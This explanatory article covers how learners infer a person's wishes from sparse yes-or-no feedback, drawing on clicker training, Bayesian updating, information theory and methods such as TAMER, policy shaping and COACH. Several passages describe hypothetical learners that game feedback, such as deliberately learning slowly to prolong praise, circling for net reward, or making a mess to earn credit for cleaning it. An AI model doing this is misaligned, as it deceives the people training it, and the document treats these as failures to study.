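# Inferring what a human wants from sparse yes-or-no feedback

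## What does it mean to infer a task from yes-or-no feedback?

Inferring a task from yes-or-no feedback means working out what a person wants from signals that carry little information, such as a click, a button press or a thumbs up. Nobody describes the task to the learner. It acts, and a person occasionally reacts. Animal trainers have long worked this way, roboticists borrowed the method from them, and companies that run chatbots now collect the same kind of signal from their users.

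A party game shows the problem in a simple form. The dolphin trainer Karen Pryor describes it in *Don't Shoot the Dog*, first published in 1984. One player, the "animal", leaves the room while the others pick a trainer and agree on something the animal should do, such as standing on a chair. The animal comes back and moves about. Nobody may give instructions, but the trainer makes a sound whenever a movement brings the animal closer to doing it. The book uses a whistle, while the rules in Pryor's *The Training Game* (1995) call for a handclap or a clicker, a small device that makes a snapping noise.

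In one round, Ruth is the animal, Anne is the trainer, and the group wants Ruth to turn on the lamp beside the couch. Ruth wanders towards the lamp and hears a whistle. She returns to that spot, stops and waves her hands, but Anne doesn't whistle. Ruth walks on and gets a whistle, then bumps the end table and gets none. When one of her hands brushes the lampshade, Anne whistles. Ruth turns the shade and rocks it, but hears no whistle. She reaches up underneath it and gets another whistle, so she reaches under again, and this time she switches on the lamp.

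Ruth had not yet switched on a lamp, so Anne had never whistled for it. As Pryor insists, a trainer cannot reinforce behaviour that isn't occurring. Ruth supplied the last step from what she knew about lamps.

Pryor draws a different lesson from the game: "brains don't help". Players who stop to analyse the whistle tend to freeze. A psychologist who had announced that nobody could train him learned to walk with his hands clenched behind his back, for up to a minute at a time, and never noticed that he had learned it. So a person can learn from clicks without forming any idea they could put into words. But we can explain Ruth's new movement if she treated each whistle as evidence about what Anne wanted, and not if the whistles only strengthened old movements. Research on human teachers also supports the evidence view. *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*,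 by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, compares the two accounts and supports communication. The evidence view is also consistent with the psychologist's case, since a learner can respond to evidence without being aware of it.

### The parts of the problem

Ruth is the learner, and Anne is the *teacher*, the human whose wishes the learner is trying to infer. While Ruth was outside, the group agreed on a *task specification*, a statement of what counts as doing the task right. Theirs was a goal (the lamp is on), but it could also have been a rule or a *reward function*, which gives each situation or action a number, where higher numbers are better. Ruth's guesses along the way, such as "touch the shade" or "move the table", are *task hypotheses*, candidates for what the human wants.

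The learner's *policy* is her rule for choosing an action in each situation. It matters because a teacher can only react to what the learner does. When the philosopher Gregory Bateson played the part of the animal for Pryor's dolphin trainers, he did so many different things that the trainer could not keep up.

The whistle is *single-signal feedback*, because the only alternative to the signal is silence. *Binary feedback* has two values, such as yes and no or thumbs up and thumbs down. Dolphin trainers come close to binary feedback when they give a fish for yes and, for no, pick up the bucket and walk away for a minute. Either kind is *sparse* when it arrives for only a small share of what the learner does. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case at Meta, where users of the company's chatbot can press and hold a message to leave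 a heart, and about 0.1% of messages get one.

A *feedback channel* is one kind of signal from the teacher, such as button presses, speech, gestures or facial expressions. Even the Training Game has several, because the rules permit laughter and groans. In another round, a student trainer, Maria, stared into the middle distance so her face would not reveal the answer.

The learner also needs an *interpretation*, a hypothesis about how the teacher's wishes produce the signals the learner observes. Pryor imagines a trainer who whistles a moment too late, just as the player turns away from the light switch. On the next try the player hurries to the switch and whirls away from it, having taken the whistle to mark whatever was happening at that instant. A player whose interpretation allowed for slow trainers would have credited the approach to the switch instead. Every learner relies on an interpretation,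 whether or not its designer wrote it down, and Cederborg and Oudeyer (2014), in *A social learning formalism for learners*, describe learning algorithms themselves as interpretations.

### One click under Bayes' rule

Probability theory has an exact rule for how much a signal should change the learner's mind. The *prior* is the learner's probability for each hypothesis before an observation, and the *posterior* is its probability afterwards. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed signal if a given hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule connects them:

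P(task | signal, action) ∝ P(task) × P(signal | task, action)

The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, so the learner multiplies the two for every hypothesis and then scales the results to add up to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls the likelihood "predictive power". A hypothesis gains probability to the extent that it predicted what happened better than its rivals did.

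Suppose Ruth comes in with three hypotheses and finds them equally probable:

- turn on the lamp;
- sit on the couch next to the lamp;
- open a window on the opposite wall.

Ruth takes a step towards the lamp and Anne whistles. Suppose Ruth expects a whistle with probability 0.8 when a step leads towards the goal, and 0.1 when it leads away, because trainers sometimes make mistakes. The likelihood of the whistle is then 0.8 for the lamp, 0.8 for the couch and 0.1 for the window. The priors are equal, so Ruth can divide each likelihood by their sum, 1.7. The lamp and the couch each have a probability of about 47%, and the window has about 6%.

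One whistle has nearly eliminated the window but hasn't separated the lamp from the couch, because both predicted the whistle equally well. These posteriors become the priors for the next whistle. When it comes as Ruth's hand brushes the lampshade, the couch becomes unlikely too.

The figures 0.8 and 0.1 came from Ruth's beliefs about how Anne whistles. If Ruth believed that Anne was whistling at random, all three likelihoods would be the same, so the posterior would equal the prior and Ruth would learn nothing from the whistle.

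A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. A task is *identifiable* from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would determine it uniquely. If Anne only ever whistled for steps towards that corner of the room, her whistles would be the same whether the task involved the lamp or the couch, so the lamp task would not be identifiable from them, however many she gave.

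### Eight kinds of block

Any action has many features, and a click or whistle rewards all of them at once. A high school student called Leonard walked in with his hands in his pockets when his classmates wanted him to turn on the ceiling lights. He got several whistles while moving about that way, and after that he kept his hands in his pockets, even when he was leaning on the switch. Pryor writes that "One reinforcement cannot convey two pieces of information" and advises trainers to work on one feature at a time.

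In a simpler task, a robot puts blocks into a box. The blocks differ in three features, colour (red or blue), shape (ball or cube) and size (large or small), so there are eight kinds. The teacher wants certain kinds and presses a button when the robot picks one of them. The robot does not know which kinds the teacher wants.

A task hypothesis here is any answer to which kinds of block the teacher wants, such as "all the red ones", "large cubes" or "everything except small blue balls". The robot's policy is its rule for which block to pick up next. One reward function for the task gives a wanted block 1 and an unwanted block 0. If the robot picks a large red ball and the teacher presses, the press fits "red", "ball" and "large", much as Leonard's whistles fitted both his walking and his pockets.

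*Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (2025) studies a similar problem with a card game in which a secret rule determines how cards with several features are sorted into three piles. The human plays the cards and the robot comments on them, but the robot still has to work out which feature matters.

### Presses, predictions and wishes

A designer could build the block robot to collect presses, to predict presses, or to do what the teacher wants. When the teacher is attentive and the task is simple, all three robots may fill the box with the same blocks, so the difference is easy to miss.

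*Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers* (Cederborg, 2017) describes a good test of whether a designer wants a robot to collect button presses or to treat them as evidence of what the teacher wants. If a teacher gives more praise than blame during training and stops giving feedback once the learner has mastered the task, a robot that collects presses should learn slowly on purpose to make the praise last longer. A designer who sees this as a failure, rather than admiring the trick, wanted the robot to treat the presses as evidence.

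Predicting presses is a more modest but useful aim. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a framework in which the learner uses past feedback to estimate how strongly the trainer would approve of each action in each situation, then takes the action with the highest estimate. This works well if the trainer's approval tracks the task closely, and it needs no separate estimate of what the trainer wants.

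A model can forecast approval accurately and still be a poor guide to the task. Han and colleagues trained a model to estimate the probability that a chatbot's reply would get a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. The same model sometimes gave low scores to replies that rightly refused a request. Those scores were correct as forecasts, since people seldom put a heart on a refusal, but wrong as judgments of what the chatbot should have done.

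Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, found a much wider gap. The experiments used a small language model that trains every night on some of its own attempts from that day, which a second model selects based on the user's reaction to each one. In one experiment, the simulated customers could see the conversation but not the database behind it, so they could not tell whether the agent had done what they asked. The second model read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Reading the reactions better would not have helped, because the customers themselves lacked the information needed to judge the attempts.

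In task inference, the learner aims to do what the teacher wants. It treats button presses as evidence of what that is and weighs them along with whatever else it can observe. Customers sometimes say thank you for a failure, so "what the teacher wants" needs a careful definition. Cederborg and Oudeyer therefore judge a learner's choice by what the teacher would think of it if fully informed. A learner that pursues the presses themselves has a different aim, even if its designers meant it to do what the teacher wants.

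### Why use so thin a signal?

Speed is one reason, and the one animal trainers care about most. Pryor argues that the signal has to come at the instant of the behaviour. A trainer can blow a whistle at that instant from across a pool, but needs time to deliver a fish. Kaplan, Oudeyer and colleagues (2002) applied the method to robot dogs in *Robotic clicker training*.

A teacher who gives yes-or-no feedback also doesn't need to be an expert at the task, because the job is only to watch, judge and press a button. Knox and Stone give the example of flying a simulated helicopter, which only an expert could demonstrate but many more people could judge. They add that a trainer may know that a performance was bad without knowing why, in which case it is easier to say "no" than to give advice. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, reports an experiment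 with a later version of TAMER in which the trainers also performed the task themselves. Comparing the two sets of results, the survey concludes that the trainers' expertise did not limit what the learner could achieve.

Yes-or-no feedback is also cheap to collect. The hearts in the Meta study came from people who were already using the chatbot, and Han and colleagues assembled a million labelled replies from that traffic. The usual method, by contrast, depends on trained annotators who follow written guidelines.

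Two related problems use richer data. In learning from demonstrations, a person performs the task and the learner infers the goal by watching. However, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that demonstrations, too, leave the reward function underspecified. In learning from comparisons, a person says which of two behaviours is better, without having to call either one good. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces this approach back to work from 2011.

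For language models, comparisons usually require two answers to the same prompt, but an ordinary conversation produces only one. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes two training methods that avoid the need for a second answer by learning from a thumbs up or thumbs down on single answers. One of them comes from *KTO* (2024), where training on outputs labeled only as desirable or undesirable worked as well as comparison-based methods, or better.

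## How much can one yes or no tell the learner?

A yes-or-no answer gives the learner at most one bit of information on average. It gives the full bit only if the learner thought yes and no were equally likely beforehand and the answer depends on nothing but the task.

An answer that had probability q carries log₂(1/q) bits. If the learner gave a yes one chance in eight, a yes brings 3 bits, and if the learner was already certain of a yes, it brings none. Averaging over the two possible answers gives a quantity called *entropy*:

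H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the probability the learner assigns to a yes. The entropy is 1 bit when p is one half, and it falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. A surprising yes can carry several bits, but surprising answers are rare, so the average never exceeds one bit. *STRIDE* (2026), a paper on training language models, says that likewise a pass-or-fail reward can convey at most one bit about how to reason correctly, and that two attempts failing for different reasons may both get a zero.

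This limit also sets a minimum number of answers. If N tasks are equally likely, the learner needs log₂ N bits to identify the right one, and therefore at least log₂ N answers on average. Twenty answers can identify one task from about a million if each question splits the remaining tasks in half.

### Four trials for a rule about blocks

In the block robot example, each block is red or blue, a ball or a cube, and large or small. We assume that the teacher presses for every wanted block and no others, so silence means no, although real silence can mean other things. We also assume the robot knows that the teacher insists on some features and doesn't care about the rest.

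A rule can require red, require blue, or allow either colour. Shape and size also have three options each, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 rules, from "large red balls only" to "any block at all". The robot starts by giving each rule the same probability.

The robot picks a large red ball and the teacher presses. The press eliminates every rule that requires blue, a cube or a small block. For each feature, the rule must either require what this ball has or ignore the feature, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules remain. The press had a probability of 8/27, about 30%, and therefore gave log₂(27/8) = 1.75 bits. Silence would have left 19 rules and given 0.51 bits. Before the teacher responded, the expected information from the trial was 0.88 bits, the average of the two outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

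The robot can settle the rest by changing one feature of the ball at a time:

- If the teacher presses for a large blue ball, colour doesn't matter. If not, the block must be red.
- If the teacher presses for a large red cube, shape doesn't matter. If not, it must be a ball.
- If the teacher presses for a small red ball, size doesn't matter. If not, it must be large.

Whether the answer is yes or no, each of these trials halves the number of rules, from 8 to 4 to 2 to 1, so each gives a full bit. The total is 1.75 + 3 = 4.75 bits, which is log₂ 27. Leonard, the student with his hands in his pockets, could have used the same method. Taking one more step towards the switch with his hands out would have shown whether the pockets mattered.

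### The prior does most of the work

Now suppose the robot knows nothing about what form the teacher's wish takes. The teacher might want only large red balls and small blue cubes. Each of the eight kinds of object may be wanted or unwanted, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible sets. If all are equally likely, the robot needs 8 bits of information to identify the right one.

Every trial now gives exactly one bit, more than the 0.88 bits from the first trial above. Yet the robot learns only about the kind of block it has just tried, so it has to try all eight kinds. After a press for a large red ball, 128 sets remain. Half of them include large red cubes, so the robot's probability that the teacher wants a large red cube is still 50%. With the 27 rules, the same press raised that probability from 30% to 50%.

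The gap grows quickly with the number of features. Ten two-valued features make 1,024 kinds of block and 59,049 rules of the simple form, so identifying a rule takes about 16 bits. After one press, the robot needs ten more trials to identify the rule. Without the assumption about form, it would need 1,024 trials. In effect, the prior supplies about 1,008 of the 1,024 bits and the teacher supplies the other 16.

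A prior this strong can also be wrong. If the teacher wants large red balls and large blue cubes, the four trials above lead the robot to infer that the teacher wants only large red balls, and it never picks up a blue cube.

Real robots that learn quickly from button presses also get most of their information from other sources. In *SOLAR*, Zhang, Vikram and colleagues (2019) taught a robot arm to push a mug onto a coaster. A person signalled only when the mug was on the coaster, and the arm learned the task in about an hour, over some 250 attempts. But the robot already had more information than a few hundred yes-or-no answers could convey, because it had built a model of its surroundings from camera images of its own random movements, and the researchers had given it pictures of the finished task.

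### When success is rare

The robot with ten features still has to get its first press. A block picked at random satisfies a random rule with probability (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%, so most early trials end without a press, as the robot could have predicted. The entropy formula measures how little information the robot can expect from each of these trials.

| Chance that an attempt earns a press | Average bits per attempt | Attempts needed per bit |
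|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 in 8 | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.081 | 12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 88 |

When one attempt in 1,000 earns a yes, that yes gives the learner about 10 bits of information. But the learner waits a long time for it and learns almost nothing from each failure before it.

A learner needs at least log₂ N yes-or-no answers on average to identify one of N equally likely possibilities, and it can reach that minimum only if, at each step, some available action splits the remaining possibilities evenly. A combination lock with three dials of ten digits doesn't allow this. It has 1,000 combinations, so about ten answers would be enough if a thief could ask questions like "is the first digit below five?" But each try tests a single combination, and the only signal is whether the lock opens, so the thief needs about 500 tries on average.

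Suppose instead that the lock is worn and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct digit. The thief can now work on one dial at a time and needs at most nine tries for each, or 27 in total. The first try on a dial has a one in ten chance of producing a click, so it gives the thief 0.47 bits of information on average, about forty times as much as a try at the whole combination. Anne gave Ruth the same kind of help when she whistled for steps towards the lamp, before anyone had switched it on.

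Partial credit made a similar difference in a small experiment with language models. *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) trained a model to sort words into categories. With a strict reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, the model's average reward stayed near zero for 100,000 attempts, because exact matches almost never occurred. With a graded reward for answers close in meaning to those of a "parent" model, the average rose from about 0.1 to between 0.35 and 0.5. The rise shows that the graded reward gave the model something to learn from, but not how many exact matches it eventually produced, because the two rewards use different scales.

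### Bits per attempt in language models

Much of the recent work on how much a yes or no can tell a learner concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem, receives a reward and becomes more likely to repeat what earned it. In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker often gives the reward by marking the finished attempt right or wrong. The information in that mark is calculated the same way as for a yes or no from a human teacher.

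*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that reasoning models of the time used more than 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per attempt, so one yes or no provides less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a million tokens, it provides less than a millionth of a bit per token. In pretraining, where a model learns by predicting the next token of existing text, the paper estimates that each token still provides about 3 bits late in the process.

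Whole training runs therefore contain little feedback. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* describes one run with about 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each. Each attempt gives at most one bit, so the run gives at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero on 5.3 million attempts, which give at most two thirds of a megabyte.

These models still improved a great deal, and the most likely explanation is again the prior. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about 7.6 billion adjustable numbers on school mathematics problems, but allowed training to set only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. The model's score rose to 91%, from a starting point that the paper gives as 76% in one place and 88% in another. On a harder set of problems, the score rose from 65% to 75%. The mathematics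 needed to solve these problems can't fit in 26 bytes, so most of the ability must already have been in the model. The researchers suspect that this family of models was pretrained on similar problems.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay its author calls speculative, adds that the few bits from rewards are all about the task, while most of the bits in pretraining concern incidental details of text. On this view, reinforcement learning works when the right behaviour is only a few bits away from what the model already does, but it could not teach a model language from scratch.

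The effect of one bit on performance also varies. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that picking the best of eight trained models conveys at most three bits, yet a single bit can be enough to choose a perfect model over a poor one.

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when the right action has very little probability under the prior. They trained small language models from scratch on millions of text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a key opens a chest four times in five. Occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer works, so after two failures with the key, a player should usually switch to the hammer. The researchers controlled how often the puzzles showed this switch, then trained the models further with rewards for solving puzzles.

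When the training puzzles included the switch to the hammer in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 runs with small groups of attempts learned it. None of 90 runs learned it when the rate was 1 in 232 or lower. The rewards kept reinforcing the key, which reduced the models' already small tendency to try the hammer by a quarter to a half.

The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same puzzle, so it learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. The researchers could predict a run's chance of learning the switch from the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. That chance was 10% with about 10 such groups, 50% with 35 and 90% with 80. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch even at a rate of 1 in 232.

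Designers can get more information from each yes or no by keeping the success rate near one half. In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a model eight attempts at each programming task. If only one or two succeeded, they started new attempts partway through a successful one, and if six or seven succeeded, they started partway through a failed one. A 14-billion-parameter model reached the ordinary method's best score in half the time, and a 32-billion-parameter model did so 1.55 times as fast. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel notes in *bits per sample* that playing against an equally strong opponent has the same effect, because each side wins about half the games.

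### The cost of wrong answers

If a person presses yes or no at random, the answers carry no information about the task, even though each answer can have an entropy of one bit. The information the learner gains from an answer is the answer's entropy minus the uncertainty that would remain about the answer even if the learner knew the task.

If the teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and the learner thinks yes and no equally likely, errors remove H(0.1) = 0.47 bits from the one bit an answer could carry, leaving about 0.53. Identifying one of the 27 block rules with near certainty then takes at least nine answers on average, rather than about five without errors. At an error rate of 40%, an answer carries 0.03 bits, and the learner needs more than thirty answers to gain one bit.

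The learner can also try the same block three times and go with the majority answer, which reduces a 10% error rate to 2.8%. This works only if the mistakes are independent. A teacher who has misunderstood the task, or who can't see the blocks properly, may make the same mistake all three times.

Inattention is a common source of error, and *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) analyzes how it affects people's choices between two options. People may split evenly between two answers because the answers are equally good, or because one contains a serious flaw that few of them notice. A learner that sees only the choices can't tell which is the case.

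In Xing's model, the number of judgments needed to find out which option is better is proportional to 1/(β²δ²), where δ is the real difference in value and β measures how much attention people pay to it. Halving the attention therefore quadruples the number of judgments needed. In visual comparisons that Xing analysed, the sharpness of people's judgments varied sixfold. By this formula, one judgment from the sharpest person would be as informative as 36 from the least sharp. The time people took to answer also indicated the size of the difference, which a single choice did not.

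### Choosing what to try

A learner can learn more from each answer by choosing its trials well, an approach called *active learning*. The simplest strategy is to pick the trial whose answer is hardest to predict, at least when all answers are equally reliable.

The block robot should change one feature after a press and all three after no press. After the press for the large red ball, changing one feature gave a full bit. Changing all three would have given only 0.54 bits, because just one of the eight remaining rules, "any block at all", would lead to a press for a small blue cube. If the large red ball had gotten no press, 19 rules would have remained. A small red ball would get a press under 4 of them, so trying it would give 0.74 bits. A small blue cube would get a press under 7, so trying it would give 0.95 bits.

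The best-known early demonstration with a complex movement is the backflip in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a project with DeepMind. A simulated robot started with random movements, and from time to time a person watched two short clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. The algorithm fitted a reward function to these choices, trained the robot on it, and selected new pairs of clips for which its predictions of the person's choice were least certain. The robot learned the flip from about 900 comparisons, which provided at most 900 bits. The comparisons took less than an hour of the person's time, while the robot practiced for about 70 hours in simulation. A reward function that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant flip.

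Comparisons helped because the robot could not do a backflip at first. If the person had answered only "is this a backflip?", the early answers would all have been no. The answer to "which is closer?" was uncertain in advance, even for the first pair, so the learner could get credit for partial progress without anyone having to define the steps.

Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, proved a guarantee for plain good-or-bad answers. Their learner first explores its surroundings with no feedback at all. It then selects a small set of situations and actions from that experience, choosing each one where the teacher models that are still plausible disagree most, and asks a person to label the actions good or bad. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of questions it needs is at most proportional to

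T × d² / Δ²

where T is the number of steps in an episode, d measures how complicated the teacher's judgments can be, and Δ is how far the teacher's accuracy stays above 50%. A teacher who is right at least 80% of the time has a Δ of 0.3. At 60%, Δ is 0.1 and the bound is nine times as high.

The bound doesn't grow with the complexity of the environment or with how close to perfect the final policy has to be. Both increase the amount of exploration, which requires nothing from the person. In a simulation, the learner needed about 70 questions to come within 0.02 of the best possible result when it chose its questions, and about 200 when it didn't. To come within 0.01, it needed about 2,000 steps in the environment but only 150 questions.

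The guarantee rests on several assumptions. Every action must be either good or bad, and the real teacher must be among those the learner considers possible. For every action, the teacher must be right more often than wrong by a fixed margin. The environment must have a manageable number of states or a particular linear structure. The teacher must also answer every question, and users who leave a heart on one message in a thousand don't meet that assumption.

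### What L* needs besides yes and no

Success at some tasks depends on the whole sequence of actions. Suppose the teacher wants the box to contain an even number of red blocks. No single block is right or wrong, so the robot has to track whether the count so far is even or odd. A *finite automaton* can represent rules like this. It has a fixed number of states, moves between them as it reads a sequence, and accepts or rejects the sequence at the end. The rule about red blocks needs two states, one for even and one for odd.

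*Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) gave an algorithm called L* that learns any such automaton from two kinds of question. In a *membership query*, the learner presents one sequence and the teacher answers yes or no to whether it is acceptable. In an *equivalence query*, the learner presents a complete automaton and the teacher says whether it is the right one. If it isn't, the teacher must supply a *counterexample*, a sequence that the proposed automaton gets wrong.

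L* starts with membership queries about very short sequences and records the answers in a table. If two beginnings give the same answers with every ending tried so far, L* treats them as the same state. In the red-block example, "one red" and "three reds" become the same state. Once the table is consistent, L* builds an automaton from it and submits it to the teacher to check. If the teacher replies with a counterexample, L* adds that sequence and all its beginnings to the table and repeats the process. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) summarises Angluin's guarantee that L* finds the smallest correct automaton in time polynomial in the automaton's size and the length of the longest counterexample.

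Membership queries alone are not enough unless the learner knows a limit on the automaton's size. However many sequences the learner has tried, infinitely many automata agree on all of them and differ on some longer one. Equivalence queries alone would suffice in principle, since the learner could propose every automaton in turn, smallest first, but this could take an enormous number of proposals. *Active Learning of Upward-Closed Sets of Words* (2025) uses Angluin's term "minimally adequate teacher" for a teacher who can answer both kinds of query.

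A counterexample also carries more than one bit, because it picks out one sequence from a great many and saves the learner from searching for it. A teacher with only a button can provide something close to a counterexample by watching the robot act on its current automaton and pressing at the first mistake. But if no mistake occurs, the robot can't be sure its automaton is right.

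## What does a press mean, and what does silence mean?

The block robot correctly interpreted a press as yes and silence as no. Real teachers don't follow such a simple rule, and designers have interpreted a press as a reward to collect, a judgement of the last action, a sign of improvement or a hint about what to do next. A learner with the wrong interpretation can learn the wrong behaviour even if its teacher never makes a mistake.

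### Presses as rewards to add up

Reinforcement learning can treat the feedback as reward. A yes counts as +1 and a no as −1, and the learner looks for the behaviour that earns the highest total over time, usually counting later rewards a little less than immediate ones. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) mentions two systems that had some success this way, one that controlled a prosthetic arm and one that took part in conversations in an online chat room.

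A learner of this kind goes wrong if it can earn a net positive reward by walking in a circle. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, tested whether people's feedback creates such circles. They asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden. After each step, the participant set a slider anywhere from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1).

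One six-step route goes up the path and back through the garden to the starting point. The feedback each person gave along this route added up to +1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 people, because praise for good steps outweighed punishment for bad ones. A dog that wanted to collect rewards would therefore keep circling instead of going into the house.

Discounting later rewards wouldn't necessarily prevent this. If a lap brings two scoldings worth −0.5 each, followed by four praises worth +0.5 each, its total value after discounting is positive for any learner that values a reward one step later at more than about 79% of an immediate one. When asked about the same sequence of scoldings and praises, 92% of the participants said a dog would prefer it to nothing.

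A second experiment tested whether people would stop rewarding a dog that took advantage of them. In it, 37 people each trained one dog over eight simulated days. The dog walked perfectly on the sixth and seventh days, then went round the loop on the eighth. People had become less generous by then, but the loop still earned +0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 gave it a positive total. Ho and colleagues later had participants train actual learning algorithms, including some that collected rewards, and again found a strong bias towards using feedback as communication.

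Cederborg writes that people routinely give more reward for solving a problem than punishment for creating it. A learner that adds up rewards could therefore increase its total by making a mess and cleaning it up.

Knox and Stone's TAMER also treats feedback as numbers, but it avoids the loop because it chooses each action using only the feedback predicted for that action. Later praise therefore can't make a step into the garden attractive.

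The size of the rewards can still make TAMER learn the wrong behavior, as MacGlashan and colleagues showed with a small wheeled robot. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever a ball was in view and drive forward when there was only a cylinder. The researchers first rewarded it many times in quick succession for staying still in front of the ball, which TAMER added up into one large reward. Then they taught it to drive forward for the cylinder. When they put out both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, so they rewarded it once, but it then drove forward. That reward was so much smaller than the earlier total that it lowered TAMER's estimate for staying still below its estimate for driving forward.

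Treating presses as rewards can work well when the learner also has another source of reward. In *FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020), a person labeled actions and situations in two Atari games as good or bad, and neural networks learned to predict these labels. The learner received the game's own points plus a bonus for taking an action that the networks confidently predicted to be best. In the bowling game, it averaged about 180 points, compared with about 150 for a human expert.

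### Presses as verdicts on an action

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, take a yes to mean "that action was right" and a no to mean "that action was wrong". A press then has no size, and the learner only has to estimate how likely each action is to be right:

P(right) = C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

C is the teacher's reliability, meaning the probability that a press is correct, and d is the number of yeses for the action minus the number of noes.

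This is Bayes' rule with a prior of one half. If C is 0.8, a yes is four times as likely after a right action as after a wrong one, so each yes multiplies by four the odds that the action was right, and each no divides them by four. When the yeses outnumber the noes by three, the odds are 64 to 1, which is a probability of 0.985. Three yeses and no noes give the same estimate as ten yeses and seven noes. As long as C is above 0.5, another yes always raises the estimate, so one reward can't undo a burst of earlier ones as it did with TAMER.

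The learner can combine this estimate with its own experience by multiplying the two sets of probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Suppose a game character's own experience gives "left" 60% and "right" 40%, while the teacher's presses give "left" 20% and "right" 80%. The products are 0.12 and 0.32, so after rescaling, the character should go right about 73% of the time.

Griffith and colleagues tested the method with a simulated teacher in small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. When the teacher was right only 55% of the time, the Pac-Man learner did about as well as it would have without a teacher. Three methods that convert presses into numerical rewards did worse than a learner with no teacher. The comparison was somewhat unfair to them, because the researchers had tuned those methods' settings for a perfect teacher.

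Human teachers did better than a simulated one in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015). Twenty-six volunteers judged the moves in videos of Pac-Man games, and their presses went to a learner that assumed a reliability of 0.7. Over 1,000 games on one board, the learner averaged 462 points with the volunteers' presses, 444 with the simulated teacher's and 426 with none. The simulated teacher knew only one way to win and marked moves as wrong if they belonged to other winning routes. The researchers suggest that people did better because they approved of several good strategies.

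Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) compared an algorithm that treated presses as verdicts with two that averaged them as numbers, in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*. Volunteers trained a virtual dog to chase away rats that approached from 12 points around the screen. The verdict algorithm learned the task perfectly in 53% of training sessions, and the other two did so in 17% and 19%. The verdict algorithm also used only the last press for each rat, so a trainer could immediately correct a mistaken press.

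But many people don't judge single actions. In the first dog experiment by Ho and colleagues, 17 of the 39 participants rewarded right steps and punished wrong ones, as this interpretation requires. Another 17 rewarded the dog for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. Most of them had mentioned the house when asked about the task beforehand, so they hadn't simply misunderstood it. A learner that treated their rewards as judgments of each step would conclude that walking toward the house and walking away from it were both right.

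### Presses as comparisons

A press depends on the learner's past behaviour as well as its current action, so it isn't simply a verdict on that action. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this by asking people to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided some green squares. In the first two rounds, some dogs walked straight through the green squares, some took an unnecessarily long route around them, and some took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the long route.

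The researchers averaged people's responses to the first step of that third round, on a scale from −50 to +50. People whose dog had been walking through the green squares saw an improvement and gave the step +9.8. The same step was a disappointment to people whose dog had gone the long way all along, who gave it −18.3, and to those whose dog had been taking the best route, who gave it −10.8.

The paper proposes that people's feedback resembles the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour in the same situation:

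A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward the learner can expect after taking action a in situation s. V(s) is the total it can expect if it acts as it usually does. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. While the learner nearly always picks the first, V is 1 and the second action has an advantage (Q − V) of +1, so a teacher would praise it. Once the learner comes to prefer the third, V is 3 and the second action has an advantage of −1, so the same teacher would criticise it. The third action now has an advantage of zero, which would explain why teachers stop praising a learner that has mastered the task.

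COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) is a learning algorithm that uses this idea. After each press, it makes the learner's recent actions more or less likely in proportion to the feedback. It stores no estimate of the reward each action should get, so any reward for staying still makes staying still more likely. If the teacher's feedback matches the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum, meaning that no small change would improve it.

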